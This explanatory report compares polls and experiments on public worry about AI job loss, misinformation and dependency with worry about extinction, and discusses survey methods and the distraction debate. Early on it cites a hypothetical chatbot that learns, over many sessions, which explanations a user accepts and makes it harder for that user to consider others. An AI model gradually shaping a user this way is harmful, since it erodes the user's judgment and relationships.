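# Public worry about AI job loss and misinformation compared with worry about extinction: the polls and the experiments

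## Two claims about public worry over AI, and how polls measure worry

Polling firms, universities and governments regularly ask the public what worries them about artificial intelligence (AI). Their questionnaires cover immediate harms, meaning those already happening or expected soon, such as job loss, misinformation and biased decisions. Some also cover extinction risk, the possibility that AI ends the human species. "Existential risk" is a wider term that also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, even if people survive. When pollsters name several harms and ask about each, more people usually report worry about the immediate ones than about extinction.

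That ranking bears on two claims about public attention. The first is that harms that build up slowly fail to alarm people because they have no dramatic moment. The second is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Either claim might lead someone to expect a public preoccupied with extinction, so the usual ranking seems to count against both. How strongly it counts against them depends on what the pollsters measured and whom they asked.

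### Harms without a dramatic moment

Psychologists were arguing that people under-react to harms that build gradually, with no single moment of disaster, well before anyone applied the idea to AI. In an interview about climate change carried by Alabama Public Radio (2019), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert agreed that people accept gradual changes more readily than abrupt ones. He said people would have been outraged if Miami Beach had flooded completely thirty years ago. His theory allows that people already hurt by the weather, such as farmers with ruined crops, do get angry, because the damage has reached them personally.

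Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They imagine a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts, and the person finds it harder to consider others. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens with every system. They give three reasons why such a harm would escape notice. It lacks a "comparable moment that attracts attention". Its cause is hard to pin down, since the chatbot may have made a user lonely, or the user may have turned to it because they were already lonely. It is also hard to measure, because researchers must first choose an outcome, a baseline and a period long enough to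 show a change.

Li and colleagues call the resulting error "trajectory neglect": people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They ask that slow-building harms get attention as sustained as existential threats do, without ranking them higher. Their criticism is aimed mainly at the people who assess AI systems. They mention the general public only in remarking that the severity and visibility of existential threats help explain why these threats attract so much public attention, and they cite no survey to support this. Polls can test that remark, but they cannot show whether a company's safety team overlooks slow changes in its users.

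Immediate harms and slow-building harms overlap, but they are not the same. A wrongful arrest after a faulty face match is immediate and happens on a known date. Trust in news may also be declining already, but no single day marks the decline. Job loss can be sudden, as in a layoff, or gradual, as when a profession hires slightly fewer graduates each year. A slow-building harm may even end in an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which misinformation, surveillance, economic disruption and similar harms weaken institutions until a modest shock causes irreversible collapse. A poll that finds more worry about misinformation than about extinction therefore compares a present harm with a possible future one, not slow harms with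 sudden ones. It can count against the claim about slow-building harms only to the extent that respondents were thinking of misinformation as a slow-building harm.

### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction from AI lowers attention to its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) use that name in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They trace the underlying worry, that misguided fears about AI divert resources, to a 2016 commentary in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo.

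The dispute intensified in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, then left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to pay attention to risks experts had been describing for years.

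Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence, given in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike their critics, the organisers thought the most severe risks got too little attention. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about these risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called it reckless to prioritise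 present harms exclusively and equally reckless to ignore them.

Critics replied within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that a global priority ought to be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, a war with a nuclear-armed state and climate change were already under way. The critics added that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. In late June a *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", compared the extinction warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

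Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist, put the charge most bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The article appeared online in August 2023 and in print in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". The harms they list are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They write that company laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" with papers that nobody outside can check. They warn the public too, but they mainly want to win back the attention of regulators.

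The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial first with Matthew Connelly, in the July 2023 draft *Nature and the Machines*, and then alone, in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The later paper starts from the rule in risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. With eight billion lives at stake, Price thinks the tolerable risk should be far lower, and he offers commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit. So anyone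 who wants to set the warnings aside has a much heavier burden of proof than those who raise them.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, provided someone claims it could cause a large enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but denies that it applies to AI, where leading researchers put the probability of disaster far above the tiny values the objection depends on. Like Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, he also asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

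Price answers the objection that extinction is too speculative to discuss, and answers it well, but he says much less about whether discussing it has a downside. He concedes that time and money are finite and recommends a joined-up approach, which critics say they are not getting. Whether extinction warnings crowd out attention to immediate harms is a factual question with at least two parts, one about individuals and one about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi tested the first part and found that participants stayed more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, even after reading headlines about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the whole matter as contested because evidence about individuals leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' time. Hanna and Bender's complaint is mostly about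 these institutional effects, which a poll of the public can measure only indirectly.

### Four measures of worry

Even for individuals, "worry" covers several things that researchers can measure separately.

- **Concern** is how worried a respondent says they are when a pollster names a harm.
- **Judged likelihood** is how probable the respondent thinks the harm is, preferably by a stated date.
- **Judged severity** is how bad the respondent thinks it would be if it happened.
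- **Salience** is how readily the issue comes to mind, and how high it stands among everything else the person cares about.

A person may put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 per cent, call it the worst outcome imaginable, say she is "not too worried", and think about it only when surveyed. These four answers are compatible, though they can look inconsistent.

Survey questions can easily mix these measures. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. They later decided this wording might mix likelihood with impact, so they added one question about the chance of each outcome within ten years and another about how significant it would be if it occurred.

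The claim about slow-building harms is mainly that people don't notice them because no event draws attention to them. But a pollster who reads out "misinformation" draws attention to it, so people may report high concern on a closed list, a question with a fixed set of answers, about a harm they never think about between surveys. Stronger evidence against the claim would come from questions that people answer in their own words, or from lists that include AI alongside issues such as prices and health care. Testing the distraction hypothesis requires comparing people who have just seen a warning about extinction with similar people who have not.

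### How to read a poll

A poll's accuracy also depends on who answers it. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pollsters typically recruit a probability panel by drawing addresses at random and inviting the people who live there, so nobody can simply sign up. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who usually join online for small payments and may differ from everyone else in ways that no one has recorded. Experimenters can still learn a good deal from volunteers if they assign them to groups at random, because the comparison between groups stays fair. It is harder to use volunteers to estimate what share of a country is worried.

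Most published research on attitudes to AI has relied on volunteers. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drawing on a database of survey questions from 2014 to 2023. Of 112 studies whose sampling they could classify, 18 per cent used probability samples, 39 per cent used online samples with some correction to make them more representative, and 43 per cent used online samples with no correction.

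Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If a group makes up 20 per cent of adults but only 10 per cent of respondents, the pollster counts each respondent from that group twice. Weighting brings the sample into line on the traits the pollster chose, but does not directly correct the others. It also makes the estimate less precise, because the result then depends heavily on a few people. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the design inflate the variance of an estimate.

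A worked example comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the results of a survey of 1,330 US adults from a probability panel, which ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026. The Center weighted the answers by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and other benchmarks, and reports a design effect of 1.68. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is then:

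1.96 × √(0.25 / 1330) × √1.68 ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The 1.96 is there because 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean. The 0.25 is p × (1 − p) for a share p of one half, the value at which sampling error is largest. Without the last factor the margin would be 2.7 points. That factor means the 1,330 weighted answers carry about as much information as a simple random sample of 792 people.

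Smaller groups give much rougher estimates. The Center fielded the survey in two halves, of 659 and 671 people, with margins of error of 5.0 and 4.9 points. The margin on a difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which here is 7 points. A 5-point rise in worry from the first half to the second would therefore not be good evidence that anything had changed. Only 115 respondents were independents, and if the same design effect holds for them, their margin is about 12 points.

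Annenberg's question about jobs shows how much the result also depends on the cut-off, the point on the answer scale at which a pollster starts counting people as worried. Asked how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, 10 per cent said "very" and 18 per cent "somewhat", so a headline writer could report either 10 or 28 per cent. Another 30 per cent were not working, and leaving them out raises the 28 per cent to roughly 40.

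A poll's margin of error measures only the chance variation in a random sample. It does not account for question wording, question order, or people who refuse to take part. When a pollster reports one for an opt-in sample, it also depends on the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers resemble a random sample.

Dreksler and colleagues warn in the GovAI review that poll results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, how they sample and when they ask. Ignoring the middle answers is a common mistake. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 43 per cent saw equal risk and benefit in AI, 28 per cent saw more risk and 14 per cent saw more benefit, so a two-to-one ratio of pessimists to optimists leaves out the largest group. The object of the worry matters as much. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare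 and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2023, 64 per cent of UK adults expected robotics and AI to cause a net loss of jobs, while 14 per cent worried about their own current job. It adds that answers about automation can differ greatly between a horizon of five years and one of a lifetime. In the GovAI review, Dreksler and colleagues also caution that findings can quickly go out of date as the technology and public awareness of it change. The database the review draws on, which a laboratory at Purdue University built with partners at other universities, stops in 2023.

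## Surveys that put many AI harms side by side

Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about 20 harms that AI might cause. The AI developer Anthropic commissioned this online survey, called the Anthropic Public Record. According to Anthropic (2026), respondents flagged every harm that personally concerned them, then rated each on a five-point scale of worry.

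Job loss came first, with 64 per cent worried. Cognitive dependency, in which people who rely on AI become unable to think for themselves, came second at 56 per cent, and misinformation third at 52 per cent. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common worries. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last at 27 per cent, below other harms such as terrorism.

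Job loss ranked first in every state, and among both Democrats (67 per cent) and Republicans (62 per cent). The state figures ranged from 57 per cent in Mississippi to 71 per cent in Iowa, though some of that spread must be due to chance, because the margin of error is as high as 9 points in some states.

The item at the bottom combines a cause with an outcome. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon that kills everybody might not worry about a rogue AI, and someone else might expect a rogue AI to wreck civilisation but leave survivors. The 27 per cent therefore measures worry about one route to catastrophe, and the figure for extinction itself could be lower or higher.

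As the sponsor, Anthropic presumably made the final decisions about which harms to list and whom to count as worried. It might prefer the public to be calm about catastrophe because it sells AI, but it might also welcome some alarm, since its chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The company did publish unflattering results, including that only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Other pollsters' results are the best check on a sponsor's influence, and they mostly agree that catastrophe ranks low among people's worries.

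Anthropic gives a national margin of error of only 0.6 points, but YouGov drew the respondents from its opt-in panel, and a larger sample does not remove a bias that the volunteers share. YouGov weighted the answers by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, but not by use of AI, which is closely related to the answers. Of people who use AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who do not use it at all. A panel with too many heavy users would therefore understate the worry.

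### Where pollsters draw the line

Anthropic counted respondents as worried if they chose any of the top four points on a five-point scale, starting from "somewhat worried". Even with this generous cut-off, job loss, dependency and misinformation were the only ones of the 20 harms that worried a majority, but every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents.

A stricter cut-off would lower every figure, and it could also change the order if a few people felt very strongly about a harm that didn't worry most people. Checking this takes the full scale of answers, which the polling firm Verasight publishes. Verasight asks "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" and offers "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all", plus an answer for people unfamiliar with the topic. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (May 2026) reports a survey of 1,519 US adults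 conducted from 3 to 8 September 2025. In that survey, 86 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82 per cent about AI taking jobs, 81 per cent about bias, and 67 per cent about people developing relationships with AI.

None of those four comes near extinction. The closest Verasight item is from the previous round, with 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* puts the share concerned about that at 69 per cent. The firm reported other items from the same round in *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* and *People worry about ethics in AI training data*. Adding up the answers from the top of the scale gives these shares:

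| Harm | Extremely concerned | At least very concerned | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation in AI output (September 2025) | 33% | 58% | 86% |
| Cyberattacks using AI (July–August 2025) | 32% | 58% | 85% |
| Loss of human oversight (July–August 2025) | 31% | 58% | 85% |
| Ethical sourcing of training data (July–August 2025) | 25% | 48% | 77% |
| AI dominating humans (July–August 2025) | 21% | 41% | 69% |

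Between 33 and 86 per cent of adults were concerned about misinformation, depending on the cut-off for concern. The ranking of harms hardly changes with the cut-off, and AI dominating humans is always last. It also falls further behind the other harms as the cut-off rises, whereas a rare but intense fear would catch up. For every 100 people concerned about cyberattacks, 81 were concerned about domination at the loosest cut-off and only 66 at the strictest. Still, a large minority, a fifth of adults, said they were extremely concerned about AI dominating humans.

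Verasight's figures are also far higher than Anthropic's, though both count every answer above the lowest one as worry. On misinformation, Verasight found 86 per cent and Anthropic 52, and on jobs, 82 and 64. Worry is unlikely to have fallen that much, because the surveys took place only two or three months apart. The panels differ, since Verasight recruits partly through random addresses and random text messages, but the difference in questions is a more likely cause. Anthropic's respondents rated only the harms they had first flagged, and those who didn't flag a harm were probably counted as unworried about it.

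Anthropic also asked what concerned people *personally*, and that word may have affected the answers. In *Study Report*, a write-up of a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. describes asking 403 people in October 2025 how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Thirty-five per cent were highly concerned (one of the top two answers) about the effects on their own lives, and 55 per cent about the effects on society. About 43 per cent were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4 per cent were more concerned for themselves.

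### Lists with an item about catastrophe

The Clearer Thinking study was mainly about specific harms. Its researchers searched the internet for worries about AI, chose 16, and showed them to participants one at a time in random order. Participants rated each worry from 0, "not at all concerned", to 4, "extremely concerned". Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, and authoritarian control third. Job loss ranked fourth and was the only other worry whose confidence interval overlapped with any of the top three. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, and the possible suffering of AI systems ranked last.

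The study had no item on extinction alone. Its short definition of superintelligence was an AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". About half the participants also read a longer description, which included a warning that such a system could mean "the end of all life on earth". The longer descriptions raised concern by an average of 0.14 points across the 16 items, too little to distinguish from zero. That average covers every item, so it doesn't show whether the passage about the end of life changed the rating of superintelligence.

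Thirteenth place also makes the concern look weaker than it was, because every item except AI suffering averaged above 2, the point labelled "somewhat concerned". The average correlation between any two of the 16 concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the ratings. Participants differed more in how much AI worried them overall than in which harms worried them, so the ranking reflects small differences. The sample of 403 may also know more about AI than the public does, since 300 participants claimed at least moderate knowledge.

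YouGov asked directly about extinction in its own survey of 2,177 adult US citizens, fielded from 18 February to 1 March 2026, but the questions concerned technology in general. Most respondents were very or somewhat concerned about the effects of technology on misinformation (84 per cent), personal privacy (83), children's development (79), government surveillance (76), radicalisation and extremism (75) and political polarisation (74). Forty-one per cent were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", including 14 per cent who were very concerned, while 45 per cent were not very or not at all concerned.

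Two features of this survey weaken the comparison. First, "technology" includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so the 41 per cent for extinction is not a figure for AI, and the 84 per cent for misinformation is probably due in large part to social media. (In the same survey, 53 per cent said social media had harmed society, and 43 per cent said so of AI.) Second, people can be concerned about the effects of technology on privacy as long as it has some effect, but to be concerned that a technology *will cause* the end of the human race, they have to imagine an event that nobody has seen. That difference alone would lower the extinction figure, even among people who thought extinction far worse.

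### After September 2026

The public debate about AI had changed a good deal by the autumn of 2026. Heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". If extinction ranked low in 2025 only because people seldom heard about it, the ranking should have changed by then.

It had not. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 US adults from Ipsos's probability panel between 9 and 13 October 2026. The respondents judged how much risk the growth of AI carried of various outcomes, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each:

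- AI hacking secure computer systems, 73 per cent
- the elimination of many jobs, 65 per cent
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 62 per cent
- greater economic inequality, 54 per cent
- human extinction, 33 per cent

Ipsos put some questions to only half the sample, which raises their margin of error from 2 points to 2.8. The 3-point gap between jobs and decisions is too small to rely on, but the 21-point gap between inequality and extinction is large enough. Extinction ranked below both inequality and the loss of decision-making in every party group. It worried 40 per cent of Democrats, 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans. Republicans were also much less worried than Democrats about inequality (36 per cent against 66), so the gap between inequality and extinction was far narrower among Republicans.

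This list allows the cleanest comparison because the item is "human extinction", the question is about AI, and the panel is a probability sample. The cut-off is also strict. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the poll from iDNES.cz, describes the job-loss answers as "high or very high" risk, which leaves out anyone who saw a moderate risk. The poll's 33 per cent can't be read as a rise from Anthropic's 27 per cent, because the panels, questions and scales differ.

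"High risk" is also an awkward phrase in a question about extinction. Most people would take a high risk of job losses to mean that job losses are likely. With extinction, one respondent might reserve "high" for a probability above one half, while another might call a 5 per cent chance intolerably high. Price's argument that tolerable risk shrinks as the stakes grow supports the second usage. ABC News itself notes that the 33 per cent, though smaller than the other figures, concerns "the most dire of consequences".

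How respondents rank catastrophe also depends on how the pollster describes it. An Associated Press-NORC poll asked about priorities for the government, not about harms. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 8 October that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce. A year earlier, Verasight had found a similar tie between loss of human oversight and cyberattacks. "Human control" can mean a doctor checking a diagnosis or a person being able to switch off a superintelligent system, so respondents who endorse it may not have catastrophe in mind. Still, immediate harms are not the only ones that reach the top of these lists. People also respond differently to questions about extinction that stand alone. Quinnipiac University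 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

| Survey | Field dates | Respondents | Highest harms | Item nearest to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Oversight 85%, cyberattacks 85% | AI dominating humans, 69% |
| Verasight | 3–8 September 2025 | 1,519 adults | Misinformation 86%, jobs 82%, bias 81% | None |
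| Travis M. | October 2025 | 403 online participants | Misinformation, scams, authoritarian control | Superintelligence, 13th of 16 |
| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Job loss 64%, dependency 56%, misinformation 52% | Rogue AI destroying civilisation, 27%, last of 20 |
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Misinformation 84%, privacy 83%, children's development 79% | End of the human race from any technology, 41% |
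| ABC News | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Hacking 73%, job loss 65%, loss of own decisions 62% | Human extinction, 33% |

Only the last two rows mention extinction explicitly, and only the last is about extinction from AI. Verasight's September round adds nothing to the comparison. The Anthropic, Clearer Thinking and earlier Verasight surveys measure related fears of a rogue AI, superintelligence and domination. Still, in five surveys with different wordings and panels, the item closest to extinction falls well below the leading immediate harms. The top harm varies by survey. Job loss came first in Anthropic's survey, misinformation in three others, and hacking in the October 2026 survey.

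### Do slow-building harms rank high?

If people overlook gradual harms, they should rank them low even when a survey lists them. A rough way to check is to separate harms that happen on a particular date, like a scam, from those that don't, like widening inequality, though many harms, such as misinformation, can be sudden or gradual.

The Clearer Thinking ranking is the longest complete one, so it is the best place to try this:

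| Rank | Concern | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Either |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | Sudden |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Either |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | Either |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Gradual |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Sudden |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Gradual |
| 8 | Ideological bias | Gradual |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | Either |
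| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Either |
| 11 | Inequality | Gradual |
| 12 | People using AI secretly | Either |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Sudden |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Gradual |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Gradual |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | Unclear |

The six gradual concerns have an average rank of 10 and the three sudden ones an average of 7, where 8.5 is the middle of the list. Counting the six "either" items as gradual brings the gradual average to 8.25. Either way, gradual harms are neither near the top nor at the bottom. The differences are also unreliable, because there are only three sudden items, most concerns below third place have overlapping confidence intervals, and another reader might classify several items differently. For example, superintelligence could count as gradual if control slipped away by degrees, as in the accumulative catastrophe that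 Kasirzadeh describes.

The other lists also show no simple rule about whether sudden or gradual harms worry people more. In October 2026, hacking came first and extinction last, though both are sudden harms, and the gradual loss of decision-making and rising inequality fell between them. Anthropic's respondents worried more about cognitive dependency, a very gradual harm, than about criminal use or terrorism. Verasight's respondents worried more about a sudden harm, with 85 per cent concerned about cyberattacks and 67 per cent about people's relationships with AI. The YouGov list consists largely of gradual harms, such as damage to children's development and political polarisation, and roughly three-quarters of Americans or more were concerned about each of those.

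Speed of onset predicts concern poorly. Anthropic suggests that familiarity matters, because its leading harms all have forerunners, with automation preceding AI job loss, smartphones preceding dependency on AI and social media preceding AI misinformation. The Clearer Thinking ranking fits this fairly well. Propaganda, fraud and state surveillance are all older than AI and take the top three places, while superintelligence, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI systems are new and rank thirteenth, fifteenth and sixteenth. But Anthropic offered this explanation after seeing the results, and one could find a forerunner for almost any harm. Terrorism, for example, also has one but did not reach Anthropic's top five.

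A more basic limit of these lists as evidence of neglect is that pollsters can only list harms that someone has already noticed, so a slow-building harm that the public had truly overlooked would not appear in any ranking. The Clearer Thinking researchers built their list from worries that people were voicing online, and they name several that became prominent while the study was under way, too late to include, such as the effects of data centres on nearby communities and the environmental cost of their power and water. About six months later, in Chapman University's spring 2026 national survey of American fears, AI hurting the environment ranked just below high medical bills, which came eighteenth among all fears, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). In the October poll, 72 per cent of adults opposed a new data centre in their own community.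 A mostly gradual harm that was missing from the Clearer Thinking list thus became prominent within a year. That counts against the idea that people never notice such harms, but it also shows that a closed list can miss one while it is building.

### Whether job loss is slow-building

Job loss is near the top of almost every list, so how one classifies it matters a good deal. The poll wordings make this difficult because none specifies how quickly jobs would be lost. Clearer Thinking's short definition was "the large-scale replacement of human labor by automated AI systems". The ABC News poll asked about the elimination of many jobs. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of the 4,446 adults in a mid-August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned about AI putting "too many people out of work permanently", though political chaos came first in that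 poll. A respondent could read any of these wordings as a wave of layoffs next year or as a slow decline over a generation.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why a gradual harm escapes notice: it has no striking moment, its cause is unclear, and it is not easy to measure. These reasons are a better test, and job loss fits them only in part. A layoff has a date, though a beginner whom no firm hired may never learn why. The cause is often unclear, since a company that cuts staff may have several reasons. Job loss fits the third reason least, because governments publish employment figures every month, and nobody does the same for dependence on chatbots or trust in news. Fear of machines replacing workers is also more than two centuries old, and Clearer Thinking's longer description of the item mentions the spinning jenny and the Luddites.

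People who fear job loss may not picture it as gradual either. In the Los Angeles Times report, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch describes self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, and he counts his own job among those at risk. The scene is vivid and, like Gilbert's account of the farmers, includes an identifiable person who loses out, though Theusch's loss is still to come. One driver is only an anecdote. But the high rank of job loss would be surprising only if people responded to nothing short of a disaster, and neither Gilbert nor Li and colleagues hold that view.

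Small changes in wording also affect where job loss ranks among people's worries about AI. In the Chapman survey, AI hurting the economy ranked seventh among all fears, while AI replacing people at work ranked lower, though still in the top 25. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, describes a Fox News poll, released on 23 April 2026, that found the opposite order. In that poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States and 42 per cent said it hurts the national economy. Chapman measured fear, while Fox News asked whether AI helps or hurts. Both results can be true, since a person may doubt that AI is hurting the economy now and still fear that it will.

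Job loss is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim about slow-building harms. Loss of independent thinking and loss of the ability to make one's own decisions are better tests, because neither begins at a clear moment or has an official statistic. Majorities worried about both, 56 per cent in late 2025 and 62 per cent in October 2026, although the second figure comes from a different question with a stricter cut-off.

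### Who worries about dependency

People can be affected by a widely feared harm without noticing it. Anthropic asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of the 56 per cent who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of the 44 per cent who did not worry about it.

Roughly a quarter of Americans said they would significantly miss AI. About 11 per cent of the whole sample said this and also worried about dependency, while about 15 per cent said it and did not worry. Anthropic calls the worry "mostly anticipatory". It was more common among people who never use AI at work (62 per cent) than among those who use it there daily (46 per cent).

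One explanation, which fits the claim about slow-building harms fairly well, is that reliance grows a little with each use, no single use feels like a loss, and the most reliant people are the least likely to see a problem. Li and colleagues' imagined chatbot user is in a similar position. If this is right, the public has noticed the harm in general, but the people undergoing it have not noticed it in themselves.

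But less worrying explanations fit the numbers just as well. People who dislike the idea of depending on AI may avoid it, and so would have little to miss. People who use it heavily may have learned that it hasn't harmed their thinking. Disruption is also a poor measure of dependency, since an office worker may miss an AI system that drafts routine letters without having forgotten how to write one.

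In a separate Anthropic study of 81,000 users of its Claude models, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen cognitive atrophy at first hand, presumably in their students. In the Public Record, 61 per cent of people working in fields such as education and the arts worried about dependency, against 39 per cent of construction workers, according to The Decoder. Teachers see the same students' work over time, so they have a chance to notice a slow decline that the students would miss. They may also be reacting to students who hand in work that AI wrote, which is weak evidence that those students have lost an ability. Separating these possibilities would take repeated tests of what the same people can do without AI, since a survey records only what people believe.

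## Surveys that compare countries

Almost all the figures so far come from Americans. If people everywhere worry more about immediate harms than about extinction, surveys in countries with different labour markets and different news should show the same pattern. Dreksler and colleagues, whose review draws mainly on American and British surveys, warn against assuming that the pattern holds everywhere, because attitudes to AI can differ considerably between cultures and regions.

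The ideal test would ask probability samples in many countries about the same list of AI worries, including both job loss and human extinction. Pollsters have run parts of that test.

### Five countries in June 2025

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. American surveys had the opposite order. Verasight found more concern about jobs than about relationships with AI, and in the Clearer Thinking study jobs ranked fourth and relationships fifteenth.

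Wording may explain much of this. The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a press release about the survey, describes the 57 per cent as concerned about "mass unemployment", a much worse outcome than some effect on jobs. It describes the 60 per cent as concerned about AI "replacing human relationships", whereas Verasight asked about people developing relationships with AI. With some 10,000 respondents, the 3-point gap is probably not due to chance, but milder wording about unemployment could easily reverse it.

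The survey is less informative about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues write that around 60 per cent of people are concerned about loss-of-control scenarios "in various polls", citing Seismic's survey and a 2023 international survey by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That would put concern about loss of control level with concern about relationships and jobs. They also cite Seismic's survey as evidence that the public thinks catastrophe from AI unlikely. Both can be true, since people can worry about something they think unlikely. But they give no percentage for extinction or mental health, so their figures cannot show how far extinction falls behind the other harms. Seismic later included extinction in a test of campaign messages, but that test covered only the United States and measured which messages might move people to act.

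Seismic's stated purpose includes creating "urgency" about AI, so it has a reason to find a worried public. Its press release calls parts of public opinion "tinder-dry" and predicts that one scandal could set them ablaze. But when the survey asked respondents whether AI made them hopeful about the future, about a third were hopeful, a third fearful and a third in between. The foundation's published numbers also need some care, because the press release says 67 per cent of parents would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI, while the paper says 69.

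The five-country averages also hide differences between countries. Half of Americans, but only 37 per cent of the French, said that a partner's deep emotional or romantic relationship with an AI would be the same as infidelity. When Seismic sorted respondents into types, it weighted each country equally. If it did the same for the headline figures, Poland counts as much as the United States, which has about nine times as many people.

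### Fifteen countries and the fear of losing control

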